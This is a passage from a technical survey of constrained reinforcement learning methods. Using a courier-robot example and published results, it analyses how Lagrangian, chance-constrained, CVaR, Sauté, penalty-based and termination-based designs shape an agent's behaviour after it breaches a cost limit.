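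These controllers adjust $\lambda$ between rounds of training in response to an average, not to anything that happens within an episode. Controlling the average better need not reduce the number of very bad episodes. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian training, even after considerable tuning. On a simulated driving task, the PID version had a lower mean cost than the ordinary version (13.7 against 16.7), but 1% of its episodes cost more than 83, while 1% of the ordinary version's episodes cost more than 64.

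### Putting the multiplier into the state

A multiplier can respond during the run if the policy takes it as an input. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) propose this in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* for a different reason. For some problems, no fixed multiplier produces the right behaviour. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region. Under all but one choice of multipliers, the best policy neglects at least one of the first two regions. Under the remaining choice, every policy is equally good, so the multipliers don't identify the right one. The fresh courier has the same problem when the multiplier is 0.2.

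Their method trains one policy that covers many values of $\lambda$. During execution, $\lambda$ starts at zero and is updated after every fixed number of steps, rising if the agent fell short of its requirement and falling if it exceeded it. $\lambda$ is therefore a running total of the agent's shortfall, except that it cannot go below zero. The policy has already learned what to do at each value, so it responds immediately when $\lambda$ changes. In their small example, it switched behaviour at the same update where the multiplier crossed its threshold. An ordinary method that learned as it went crossed the threshold at about update 382,000 but switched at about 390,000, because it had to relearn the policy first.

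For the courier, the equivalent would be a limit of 1 unit of damage per delivery on average. With a step size of 0.06, the first delivery is rough because $\lambda = 0$, and it raises $\lambda$ to 0.24. One careful delivery lowers $\lambda$ to 0.18, below the threshold of 0.2, so the third delivery is rough and raises $\lambda$ to 0.42. Four careful deliveries return it to 0.18, and from then on about one delivery in five is rough. The penalty per unit of damage now depends on the courier's record and rises after a period of high damage.

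But $\lambda$ also comes back down. The courier's eighth delivery takes its total to 15 units, which would break a limit of 10 for the first ten deliveries, and on the thirteenth it drives roughly again. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove their guarantee for long-run averages, in which later restraint makes up for any finite excess. The guarantee also assumes that some policy meets every requirement with some margin. If the limit is a fixed total and the courier has already passed it, no such policy exists for the rest of the day, and $\lambda$ again climbs indefinitely.

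Yu and colleagues add the running constraint total to the state and penalize changes in it through a Huber function, which is quadratic near zero and linear further out. The penalty per unit of further cost therefore rises with the excess and then levels off, so it is neither constant nor unbounded. A multiplier can also vary between states, as in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

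### Limits on the probability of a breach

A chance limit looks like a small change to the expected-cost limit, but it has a very different effect on the price. The probability that an episode exceeds $d$ is the average of an indicator, $\mathbf{1}\{C(\tau) > d\}$, which is 1 if the episode goes over and 0 if it does not. The Lagrangian for a tolerated probability $\delta$ is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[R(\tau) - \lambda\,\mathbf{1}\{C(\tau) > d\}\Big] + \lambda\delta .$$

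This is the one-off constant penalty with $\lambda$ as the constant, so once the courier has broken the limit, it prefers the all-rough plan no matter how high training sets $\lambda$.

The best policy under a chance limit exploits this. For the fresh courier with $d = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the best policy is to make two rough deliveries on 95% of days, for a reward of 12, and ten on the other 5%, for a reward of 20. It violates the limit on exactly the permitted 5% of days and causes 50 units of damage on each of them.

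Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures how bad the worst episodes are, not how many exceed a threshold. At a level $\alpha$ of 0.95, it is the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes. A standard formula expresses it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(0,\, C(\tau) - \eta)\big]\right\},$$

where the best $\eta$ is the cost at which the worst 5% begins. If the designer requires $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \le d$ and attaches a multiplier to that limit, cost below $\eta$ is free and each unit beyond it has a price of $\lambda/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.95$ that is $20\lambda$. The average of the worst episodes cannot be less than the cost at which they begin, so whenever a policy satisfies the limit, $\eta$ is at or below $d$. An episode that has passed $d$ is therefore in the region where damage has a price. The courier turns careful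 there as soon as $20\lambda$ is above 0.2, provided that it can see its running total.

| Limit on a fresh day | A best policy | Expected reward | Violation rate | Mean overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 10 | Each delivery rough with probability 0.2 | 12 | 32% | 7.5 |
| At most 5% of days above 10 | Two rough on 95% of days, ten rough on 5% | 12.4 | 5% | 40 |
| Average of the worst 5% of days at most 10 | Two rough every day | 12 | 0% | None |

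Other policies tie for best under the average-cost limit, including making two rough deliveries every day. The chance limit allows fewer breaches than occur under the policy in the first row, but each one is more than five times as large.

A practical weakness of CVaR is that an algorithm must estimate it from the worst episodes alone. With a 2% tail, a batch of 1,000 episodes provides only 20 for the estimate. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) shows that the noise in CVaR estimates, relative to CVaR itself, grows without bound as the tail shrinks. The same happens to estimates based on the indicator as breaches become rarer.

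### Investors with value-at-risk limits

Banks have used chance limits for decades under the name of value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with some small probability. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), Basak and Shapiro worked out how an investor should behave under such a limit. Their investor maximises the expected utility of wealth at a future date, and the probability that this wealth ends below a floor must not exceed a set level, such as 1%.

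The investor's problem has the same mathematics as the courier's. The limit adds a fixed bonus to the investor's objective for ending at or above the floor. In each possible state of the economy, the investor either pays for enough protection to finish exactly at the floor, or gives up the bonus and holds whatever wealth would be best without it. Protection is most expensive in the worst states, so the investor leaves those uninsured, up to exactly the permitted probability. In moderately bad states the investor ends at the floor, and no outcome falls just below it.

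The investor pays for protecting the moderate states partly by accepting less wealth in the worst states than an investor with no limit would have. For a standard family of utility functions, Basak and Shapiro prove that expected losses in large-loss states are at least as high under the limit as without it. In their numerical cases, with a floor at 90% of initial wealth, losses in the worst states were 101% to 110% of those without the limit. The limit also encourages the investor to gamble partway through. When the economy is close to the boundary between protected and unprotected states, the investor holds more stock than they would without the limit, in the hope of getting back to the floor.

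An increase of 1% to 10% is modest next to what the courier does under a chance limit, because the investor's utility function still penalizes the size of a large loss even though the VaR limit doesn't. The courier's reward includes no penalty for damage, so once the limit stops penalizing further damage, nothing else discourages it.

Basak and Shapiro propose limiting expected losses below the floor, weighted by market prices, instead of the probability of such losses. This limit on excess cost leads the investor to buy partial protection even in the worst states, so losses there are lower than those of an investor with no limit. Depending on the settings, losses under the VaR limit ranged from barely higher than under this alternative to 16 times as high.

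Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008), in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, dispute how far the criticism applies to real trading. Basak and Shapiro impose the limit once, on wealth at the final date, whereas firms normally re-evaluate it as time passes. With re-evaluation, Cuoco and colleagues find that a trader under a VaR limit always takes less risk than one without a limit and is less likely to suffer extreme losses. Basak and Shapiro report that their own results largely survive when the limit applies repeatedly, so the outcome seems to depend on how the limit is repeated. A limit on future trading losses can start afresh after a bad month, but the courier's daily total still includes past damage, so re-evaluating its limit gives the same budget of −2.

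### Two recent methods for chance limits

Lu and Yi keep the probability limit exactly as it is and make it easier to compute with. Their central tool is a table of violation probabilities. For each state $s$, remaining budget $b$ and step $h$, it gives the chance that the budget will run out before a fixed horizon. They fill it in backwards from the end:

$$q(s, b, h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\; q(s', b', h+1).$$

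Here $a$ is the action that the policy takes, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that it leads to state $s'$, and $b'$ is the budget left after subtracting the action's cost. At the horizon, $q$ is 1 if the budget has run out and 0 otherwise. When the transition probabilities are uncertain, the method uses the least favourable ones consistent with the data. It then picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose violation probability is low enough, and reports the problem as unresolved if it finds none.

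Once the budget reaches its failure value of −1, $q$ is 1 whatever the agent does next. All later actions therefore score the same on the safety check, and only reward distinguishes them. This accurately reflects the chance limit, under which the size of a breach makes no difference.

In return, it achieves more reward for the same permitted probability of a breach. Lu and Yi tested it on a simulated power grid in which a battery charges, discharges or idles, and the cost measures how severely the transmission lines are overloaded. The total cost could exceed its threshold with probability at most 0.15. With enough data, the method found the best permitted policy in all 60 trials, with a return of 4.464. Enforcing the same probability limit through a strict limit on average cost allowed a return of at most 4.455.

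Tangri and Calliess replace the probability with an upper bound on it, and this does restore a price on size. Their method, Canary, relies on Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can exceed its mean by a given amount when its variance is known. If a policy's total cost has mean $\mu$, at most $d$, and standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of exceeding $d$ is sure to be at most $\delta$ when

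$$\left(\frac{1}{\delta} - 1\right)\sigma^2 \;\le\; (d - \mu)^2 .$$

With $\delta = 0.02$, the average cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. The variance depends on the square of the total cost, so large overruns count heavily. To let the agent learn this step by step, Tangri and Calliess add the running total $y$ to the state and split the squared total into a term $c^2 + 2yc$ for each step that costs $c$ (leaving out discounting). A rough delivery that takes the courier from 12 units to 17 adds 145 to the squared total, while one that takes it from 57 to 62 adds 595.

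The effect on the whole bound also includes the mean. To first order, one more unit of cost in an episode whose total is $C$ tightens the constraint in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{1}{\delta} - 1\right)(C - \mu) + (d - \mu).$$

This is positive for any episode past the limit, as long as the policy's average is below the limit, and it grows with the overrun. For a courier with $\delta = 0.05$ and an average of 5, the marginal penalty at 62 units is almost eight times the penalty at 12. However, in episodes with total damage below about 4.7 units, extra damage slightly loosens the constraint, because it moves those episodes closer to the average and so reduces the variance.

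As with any multiplier, the penalty on cost exists only when the constraint affects the policy. If a training update cannot satisfy the bound, Canary ignores reward and reduces the bound as far as it can, or reduces the average cost if it cannot do that. Cost is therefore still penalized while the policy is failing. If the bound is slack, the penalty can vanish. In the experiments, Canary's policies stayed outside the bound in two of the three environments. In the third, a small icy grid, 22 of 30 runs settled inside it.

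Canary kept violation rates at 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6% on average against a target of 2%. An established algorithm using the indicator had rates of 3.0%, 6.0% and 4.1%. The extra safety came with much lower returns, at 81 against 203 for a simulated walking robot on a battery budget and 4.0 against 12.1 for a navigation task. Tangri and Calliess's main results cover how often episodes exceeded the limit, how much that rate varied, and how much reward the agents earned, but not the size of the overruns. It is therefore unclear whether the growing penalty made the remaining breaches any smaller.

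## Fixed penalties, growing penalties and ending the episode

A Lagrangian method penalizes each unit of cost equally before and after a breach. Some designers instead show the agent its running total, and change its reward or end the episode once the total passes the limit. This lets them aim to keep every episode within the limit, not just the average. But several of these designs leave the agent with no reason to avoid further harm after a breach.

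### Sauté RL

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) designed Sauté RL to keep agents within the limit in every episode. The method adds the remaining budget $z$ to the state and replaces the task's score with a constant whenever $z$ is negative.

The budget starts at $d$. After a step with safety cost $c_t$ it becomes

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1 and gives later costs less weight. Dividing the remaining budget by $\gamma$ has the same effect as shrinking every later cost, and it keeps the form of the update the same at every step. Sootla and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1 for Sauté in all their experiments, so their update is plain subtraction.

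They score the task with a cost to minimise, not a reward to maximise. If $g_t$ is the task cost at step $t$, the agent is trained on

$$\tilde g_t = \begin{cases} g_t & \text{if } z_t \ge 0 \\ n & \text{if } z_t < 0. \end{cases}$$

Ideally $n$ would be infinite, but learning algorithms can't work with infinite values, so the designer picks a finite value. Sootla and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable task cost approaches that of the infinite version as $n$ grows. They also prove that if the infinite version has an optimal policy with a finite expected cost, that policy is the best one that never breaks the limit. The second result doesn't apply to an agent that is already over its limit, because every policy then has an infinite cost.

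### Why every policy ties after the breach

After a breach $z$ stays negative, because safety costs can't be below zero. The agent therefore incurs a task cost of $n$ at every later step, whatever it does. If $\beta$ is the discount factor for task costs, the total from the breach onwards is

$$n + \beta n + \beta^2 n + \dots = \frac{n}{1-\beta}.$$

The right-hand side depends on neither the policy nor the size of the overrun. It equals 20,000 with the values that Sootla and colleagues use for their double pendulum task, $n = 200$ and $\beta = 0.99$. If the episode has a fixed number of steps left, the sum has fewer terms but is still the same for all policies. This tie follows from the formula. Sootla and colleagues don't report it as a finding or test for it in their experiments.

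The agent can still observe how far over the limit it is, since $z$ keeps falling after the breach, but the objective doesn't depend on the size of the overrun.

As in the earlier courier example, the tie breaks if the agent can change how many steps are left. In the Safety Gym tasks that Sootla and colleagues use, the episode ends when the robot reaches its goal, and the unsafe region is near the goal. If $n$ is positive, a robot that is over its budget does best by reaching the goal in as few steps as possible, even if the shortest path crosses the unsafe region.

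The formula also does not penalize a breach on the last step of an episode, because it applies $n$ only from the step after the breach. A programmer can fix this by checking the budget after subtracting the current step's cost.

### What Sauté's experiments found

Sootla and colleagues trained most of their agents from five random seeds and evaluated each on 100 episodes. In their simplest task, a motor swings a pendulum upright, and the safety cost is highest when the pendulum is 25 degrees from vertical. The budget was 30. When they added Sauté to three standard training algorithms, no evaluation episode went over budget. The Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms and constrained policy optimization (CPO) each went over budget in some episodes.

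In the double pendulum task, which had a budget of 40, balancing well conflicted directly with avoiding the unsafe angles. CPO and the Lagrangian version of TRPO, one of the three standard algorithms, met the limit on average. They did so by putting safety first from some starting positions and the task first from others. A few of their episodes resembled those of an agent with no limit. Sauté kept its episodes within the budget and had the best overall performance.

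The other tasks used a robot arm that must keep away from a region (Reacher) and two Safety Gym robots, Point and Car, that drive to a goal. Sootla and colleagues also published costs from the training runs for these tasks. Each cell gives the mean cost followed by the 99th percentile.

| Method | Reacher, limit 10 | Point, limit 20 | Car, limit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO with no limit | 18.2 / 19.4 | 16.2 / 55.1 | 19.9 / 68.0 |
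| CPO | 10.0 / 13.2 | 17.9 / 58.0 | 16.8 / 73.0 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 6.4 / 14.9 | 19.2 / 55.1 | 16.7 / 64.1 |
| Lagrangian TRPO with a CVaR limit | 7.8 / 17.4 | 0.9 / 33.0 | 1.0 / 39.0 |
| Sauté TRPO | 4.5 / 9.1 | 0.2 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 |

Sauté has by far the lowest extreme costs, and its task scores were only slightly lower than the others'. But the Safety Gym comparison is weaker evidence against Lagrangian methods than it seems, because Sootla and colleagues set the budget to match the average cost of the agent with no limit, which the table shows is already below 20. An expected-cost limit of 20 therefore hardly restricts the agent, and a Lagrange multiplier should stay near zero. The large gap in the 99th percentile mostly reflects the difference between limiting the average cost and limiting the cost of every episode.

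Sauté's own rare failures are harder to judge because Sootla and colleagues don't separate cost before a breach from cost after it. In the Car task, the mean cost was 0.22, although at least 99% of episodes had no cost. The remaining episodes must have averaged at least 22 units, which is over the limit. The robots could have stopped just past the limit if one episode in a hundred failed, or carried on well beyond it if failures were rarer.

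They also designed their tasks so that the agent would seldom be forced to break the limit. They fixed the positions of the unsafe regions, which Safety Gym normally scatters at random, to keep unsolvable problems out of the data. In another experiment they trained one policy on budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, and it stayed within budgets of both 40 and 80. All the starting budgets were positive, so the agent practised with a negative budget only when it had just broken the limit.

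### Choosing the constant

Sauté requires only one new setting, the constant $n$. Sootla and colleagues varied $n$ on the double pendulum with a budget of 40. Here the score is the negative of the task cost, so higher is better.

| $n$ | Mean score | Mean safety cost | 95th percentile of safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.9 | 37.6 | 39.7 |
| 10 | 71.7 | 38.4 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 79.3 | 37.7 | 39.7 |
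| 1,000 | 84.0 | 38.2 | 39.4 |
| 10,000 | 79.0 | 38.1 | 39.5 |
| 100,000 | 76.4 | 37.9 | 39.5 |

The 95th percentile stays below 40 in every row, so the differences in safety are all in the 5% of episodes with the highest cost. Raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outliers, and raising it to 10,000 or more added some. Sootla and colleagues describe the differences as small.

Setting $n = 0$ appears to work because the task costs in this experiment add up to a negative number, so the agent is in effect collecting a reward at each step. A constant of zero removes that reward after a breach. If each step had a positive cost, $n = 0$ would have the opposite effect, because breaking the limit would spare the agent every later task cost.

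Suppose that once the courier robot breaks its limit, the breaching delivery and every later one earn a constant $-n$ instead of their usual reward. When outcomes are certain, $n = 0$ is enough to keep a fresh courier within its limit, because it can always earn 1 from a careful delivery and would earn nothing from the breach onward.

This changes when the damage is uncertain. Suppose the courier has 2 units of budget and five deliveries left, and can take an express route for the next delivery only. The express route earns 2 instead of 1 but has a 10% chance of causing 5 units of damage. If the courier drives carefully throughout, it earns 5. If it takes the express route, it earns 6 with probability 0.9 and $-5n$ otherwise, for an average of $5.4 - 0.5n$. It therefore takes the risk when $n = 0$ and declines only when $n$ is above 0.8. If the chance of damage were smaller, $n$ would have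 to be larger to deter it.

A very large constant makes learning harder. With $n = 100{,}000$, a breach at the start of a 200-step episode has a discounted cost of about 8.7 million, while the score for the whole task is around 80. The same neural network has to estimate both, and an error of one part in ten thousand in the first would be about 870, more than ten times the task score. Sootla and colleagues attribute the additional outliers to numerical problems of this kind.

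### A penalty that keeps counting

The penalty in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, which combines a jump at the limit with a slope beyond it, keeps counting cost after the breach. If $y_t$ is the total cost before step $t$, the agent receives

$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } y_t + c_t \le d \\ r_t - \lambda\,(y_t + c_t)/\gamma^t & \text{if } y_t \le d < y_t + c_t \\ r_t - \lambda\, c_t/\gamma^t & \text{if } y_t > d. \end{cases}$$

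Dividing by $\gamma^t$ cancels the discount that the algorithm applies to later rewards. An episode that breaks the limit therefore has a total penalty of $\lambda$ times its total cost, and any other episode has none.

After its breach, the courier drives carefully when $\lambda$ is above 0.2, as it does under the other sloping penalties. A fresh courier stays within the limit at any $\lambda$ above 0.16, because driving roughly on all ten deliveries scores $20 - 50\lambda$, against 12 for the best plan within the limit.

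Between those two values, a fresh courier stays within its limit, but an accident can make it drive roughly for the rest of the day. With $\lambda = 0.18$, if an accident puts the courier at 12 units, each rough delivery is worth $2 - 0.9 = 1.1$, more than the careful route is worth. A designer who only checked whether the courier kept to its limit in normal conditions would not discover this.

Training can move $\lambda$ into that range. The published procedure starts from a chosen $\lambda$, multiplies it by 0.95 after each batch of episodes in which no total exceeded the limit, and stops at a floor that the designer sets. It never raises $\lambda$. Starting from 0.5, the courier's $\lambda$ would drop below 0.2 after 18 reductions, with the courier still complying with the limit. The floor therefore has to be high enough for a courier that has already broken its limit, as well as for one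 that hasn't.

Small changes to the rule can change the kind of limit it enforces. In one variant, the step that breaks the limit has a penalty of $\lambda(t+1)$ and every later step has a penalty of $\lambda$, whatever its cost. The total penalty is the same no matter when the breach happens or how large it is. The 2023 paper proves that this variant enforces a chance limit, for some tolerated probability that depends on $\lambda$. Because the penalty is flat and the reward is left in place, the courier that is over its limit takes the rough route every time. Another variant penalises only the cost above $d$ and enforces a limit on excess cost.

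The paper also derives values of $\lambda$ that are certain to be large enough for a given limit. A $\lambda$ of 16 guarantees that at most 5% of the courier's days exceed 10 units. This is the reward the courier gives up by complying, $20 - 12 = 8$, divided by $0.05 \times 10$, and it is a hundred times the value needed for the fresh courier. The corresponding formula for an expected-cost limit gives no finite value for the courier, because it divides by zero whenever some policy can use up the whole allowance without breaking the limit.

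### How well the growing penalty performs

A year later Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, compared the method with Lagrangian penalties and with Sauté's rule. In their example, an agent with a cost limit of 4 chooses among three routes. Two of them earn 8 and cost 5, and the third earns 3 and costs 3. The agent must take each route at least 10% of the time. The growing penalty makes it favour the third route once $\lambda$ reaches 1.1, whereas a Lagrangian penalty has to reach 2.6 because it also penalises the third route. With either penalty, the expected reward is 4. Under Sauté's rule the agent earns only 3, which Jiang and colleagues consider too conservative.

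That last comparison isn't quite fair, because Jiang and colleagues drop the 10% requirement for Sauté. The requirement forces the agent to break the limit in one run out of five, which is where the extra reward comes from. Without the requirement, an agent with a growing penalty of $\lambda = 1.1$ would also take the third route every time and earn 3.

The experiments test two versions of the method. Safe DQN uses only the penalty, while Safe SAC also restricts the agent to actions whose predicted total cost is within the limit. On a small grid with pits and an average-cost limit of 2, both versions met the limit after about 1,000 episodes. A competing method earned more reward but had more than twice the permitted cost. The other tests used two navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a newer version of Safety Gym, with a limit of 15. Safe SAC earned the highest reward of the methods that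 met this limit, and CPO earned about as much but exceeded it.

The penalty alone worked less well on harder tasks. In the 2023 paper, Safe DQN kept to its limit in a task with a puddle mid-map but never reached the goal, and it also failed at merging into traffic on a simulated highway. Safe SAC succeeded at both, so much of the method's success may come from its filter on actions. The results are averages of reward and cost over five runs, so they don't show how far the costliest episodes went over the limit. A penalty that keeps growing should help most in those episodes.

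### Ending the episode at the breach

A designer can also end the episode at the breach, which avoids the question of what the agent should do afterwards. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020) call this reinforcement learning with knapsack constraints in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*. An episode ends after a fixed number of steps or as soon as a total cost exceeds its budget, whichever comes first. The agent keeps the reward it has earned so far and gets nothing more. Their examples are a game that ends when the player's health runs out and a robot whose battery goes flat.

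Ending the episode at a breach changes which actions are best. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has a budget of 0.5 and two options. The first costs 0.5 and leads to a reward of 0.5. The second costs either 0 or 1 with equal probability and leads to a reward of 0.8. The second option's average cost is 0.5, so it satisfies an expected-cost limit, and the agent prefers it for its higher reward. If the episode ends at a breach, the agent collects the 0.8 only half the time, for an average of 0.4, so the first option is better.

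Only the reward it would lose deters the agent, and this shrinks as the episode goes on. A courier under this rule should take two rough routes and seven careful ones, then a rough route for its last delivery. It earns 13 instead of 12 and breaks its limit every day, because it has no further reward to lose after the tenth delivery. The plan would score the same if that last route caused 500 units of damage instead of 5. If the remaining steps would bring a negative reward, the agent even gains by ending the episode early.

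Chen and colleagues mention an alternative in which the penalty is proportional to how far the agent exceeds the budget. Their reason is that the best policy is very hard to learn when costs can take any value, because a tiny difference in the remaining budget can decide whether an action ends the episode. A penalty that grows gradually removes this abrupt change. It also gives the agent an incentive to keep an overrun small, although their reason was unrelated to behaviour after a breach.

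Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, also assume that an episode ends at a violation. They train two policies. One pursues the task, and the other takes over when the estimated risk of a future violation is too high. The cost $C$ is 1 in a state that violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, so in effect the first violation is the breach. The risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

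$$Q(s, a) = C(s) + \big(1 - C(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s', a')\big],$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. In the experiments, Recovery RL traded violations against task successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on a physical robot.

The "recovery" takes place before a violation, though. In a state where $C$ is 1, the second term disappears and the risk is 1 for every action. If the robot kept running, the recovery policy would take over, but it chooses actions by minimising risk, so it would have no guidance until the robot happened to reach a state that didn't violate the constraint.

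In a simulator this never matters, because the episode is over and there are no more choices to make, but the real world carries on. Thananjeyan and colleagues open their paper with a robot that tips over a carton of milk while taking it out of a fridge. Someone then has to wipe up the milk and replace the carton before the robot can go on learning. Treating the episode as over assumes that someone will do this, but there may be no one there when the robot is at work.

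A courier trained in episodes that end at a breach has never made a delivery with its budget exceeded. If its owner leaves it running after a breach, its behaviour depends on what it learned in other situations. The training records would also understate the damage. If a courier drives roughly from the start, the simulator records only the 15 units it reaches on its third delivery, whereas a full day of the same driving causes 50. If its owner switches it off at the breach, it can't do any more rough driving, but the undelivered parcels are still in the van and the van may be stopped in the road.

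### Constraints as Terminations

Ending the episode treats a small breach and a large one alike. Constraints as Terminations, a method used to train legged robots, makes the loss of future reward depend on how severe the violation is. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling* (Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a simulated two-armed spacecraft that catches a piece of tumbling debris and stops its rotation.

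The limits here apply to each moment and not to a running total. For example, the arms may press on the debris with at most 20 newtons. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoid a cumulative budget because the policy could use it all up at the moment of impact, when a single excessive force can break the debris or knock it away. If $x_t$ is the amount by which a quantity exceeds its limit at step $t$, the chance of losing all further reward is

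$$p_t = p_{\max}\,\min\!\left(1,\; \frac{x_t}{S}\right).$$

The designer chooses $p_{\max}$, which is 0.9 for the contact force and 1 for a collision between the debris and the spacecraft's body. The scale $S$ is a moving average of the largest excess in each batch of training data. For most constraints the simulated episode continues after a violation, so the agent can still practise recovering, but the algorithm multiplies the reward at that step and every later step by $1 - p_t$.

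The chance of termination grows with the size of the excess only up to $S$, the average of the largest recent excesses. If $S$ is 10 newtons, a force of 25 newtons has a termination chance of 0.45, while forces of 30 and 60 newtons both have a chance of 0.9. As the policy improves, $S$ shrinks and the chance reaches its maximum at a lower force. Once $S$ is 2 newtons, a force of 22 newtons is as likely to end the episode as one of 60. A batch with a single 60-newton spike then raises $S$ only from 2 to 3.9, because each new batch has a weight of 5% in the average.

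The same formula could apply to the courier's running total. Let $x_t$ be its damage above 10 units, with $S = 5$ and $p_{\max} = 0.5$. At 12 units, each careful delivery has a termination chance of 0.2, while one rough delivery would raise the chance to 0.5 for the rest of the day. With ten deliveries left, the courier does best by making the first nine carefully and the last one roughly. At 15 units the scale has saturated, so more damage can't raise the chance above 0.5. Rough deliveries then earn twice as much as careful ones at the same risk, so the courier ignores further harm and makes all ten roughly.

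A violation can also add nothing to the penalty, because when several constraints are violated at once, the algorithm uses only the largest termination chance. For example, the thruster constraint has a $p_{\max}$ of 0.6, so using too much thrust adds no penalty while the termination chance from contact force is at its maximum of 0.9. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues see using only the largest chance as an advantage, since designers can add constraints without retuning the others.

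A scale that is too large causes the opposite problem, which Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues set out to fix. The spacecraft's body should move at no more than 0.01 metres per second while the arms are gripping the debris. During the approach it has to move at about 0.1 metres per second, which exceeds that limit by 0.09 and sets $S$ to roughly the same value. An excess of 0.01 during the grip then carries only about a 0.03 chance of termination. They instead use two constraints, a loose one that always applies and a strict one that applies only during contact, each with its own scale. The same excess then carries about a 0.5 chance. Raising $p_{\max}$ from 0.25 to 0.5 for the strict constraint accounts for part of this increase, but most of it comes from the separate scale.

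The trained policy succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials. In the successful trials, the highest contact force averaged 14.6 newtons, below the limit of 20, so the policy rarely encountered the large excesses where the penalty is flat.

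## Solvers that check whether the limit can still be met

Some methods calculate, for each state, whether the agent can still stay within its limit. Several use the answer only to rule out actions, so they give no guidance once every action is ruled out. Others use it to switch the agent's goal from pursuing reward to reducing harm once the limit can no longer be met. How much harm this prevents depends on whether the method counts every violation or only the worst one.

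### Totals that are missing from the plan

McMahan and Zhu solve problems with an anytime limit, which applies to the running total at every step, by adding that total to the state. Since there are infinitely many possible totals, they list only those the agent could reach without breaking the limit. The list starts with the initial state and a total of zero. From each entry, the algorithm considers only actions that are certain to keep the next total within the limit, and it adds every combination of state and total that those actions might produce. If the total so far is $y$ and an action has a random cost $c$, the agent may take that action only if

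$$\Pr(y + c \le d) = 1 .$$

For the courier with ten deliveries and a limit of 10, the list has 27 entries. The total is 0 before the first delivery, 0 or 5 before the second, and 0, 5 or 10 before each of the other eight. The solution is a table with a route for each entry. A total of 12 isn't in the table, so if a shelf collapses in the van and raises the total from 10 to 12, the courier's next move depends on how a programmer chose to handle a missing entry.

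The list can still contain dead ends, because the test covers only the next step. For example, a state in which a robot has used 8 of its 10 units and must use 5 more on its next step is on the list but has no permitted action. Such a state has a value of minus infinity, so the best policy avoids any earlier choice that might lead there. If the initial state has a value of minus infinity, the algorithm returns "Infeasible".

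Because the test requires certainty, a very unlikely event can make a whole problem infeasible. Suppose the courier has eleven deliveries, and even the careful route has a 1% chance of causing one unit of damage on each. If the accidents are independent, the chance of one on every delivery is 1 in $10^{22}$. No policy qualifies, though, because the total could still reach 11, which is over the limit.

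An agent that follows one of these policies can therefore breach its limit only if something happens that has zero probability in its model. It then has no instruction for its current total, and its model of costs has proved wrong.

### Why the value jumps as the budget changes

McMahan and Zhu prove that the highest reward the agent can earn under an anytime limit is a discontinuous function of the budget. The courier earns 12 with a limit of 10, because it can take two rough routes. With a limit of 9.99 it can take only one, so it earns 11. Under an expected-cost limit, the same change would reduce its reward from 12 to 11.998, because it would only have to take rough routes slightly less often.

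The value drops to minus infinity when the limit falls below the lowest one that any policy can meet. If one of the ten deliveries has only a rough route, the courier can earn 11 with a limit of 5, but no policy can meet a limit of 4.99, so the value there is minus infinity.

These jumps rule out linear programming, which works for expected-cost limits. They also make the solution sensitive to errors in the costs. If a rough route actually causes 5.01 units of damage, a courier that takes two such routes reaches 10.02, which isn't in its table.

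McMahan and Zhu's approximate algorithm allows small overruns. It rounds the running total down to a coarser grid and guarantees that the true total never exceeds $d + \varepsilon$, where the designer chooses $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the courier could have a true total of 10.3 while its rounded total is still within the limit. The algorithm doesn't treat this as a breach, so the courier would still have an instruction to follow. McMahan and Zhu also offer a version that stays strictly within the limit but has a weaker guarantee on reward.

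### Actions that fit the remaining budget

Brahmanage and Kumar apply a similar test to expected costs. Their method, Budget-Conditioned Reachability, first learns the least expected future cost that the agent can achieve after each action. If $Q_C^*(s,a)$ is that cost for action $a$ in state $s$, an agent with remaining budget $z$ may choose only from

$$\{a : Q_C^*(s,a) \le z\}.$$

These estimates don't depend on the reward, so the method can learn them separately and then search for the highest-reward policy that uses only permitted actions. It needs no Lagrange multiplier.

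When nothing is random, the agent can subtract each cost from its budget. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that in this case a deterministic policy meets the limit exactly when it always chooses permitted actions. The courier can take two rough routes, and after that only careful ones fit the remaining budget.

Exact subtraction fails when costs are random. Suppose the courier has 2 units left and must deliver to a yard. On one day in five, the only way out is a track that causes 5 units of damage, and on other days leaving causes no damage. The least expected future cost is 1, which is within the 2 units left, so the delivery is allowed. But if the courier arrives and finds only the track open, leaving would cause more damage than the remaining 2 units allow, so it has no permitted action.

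### A budget that adjusts for bad luck

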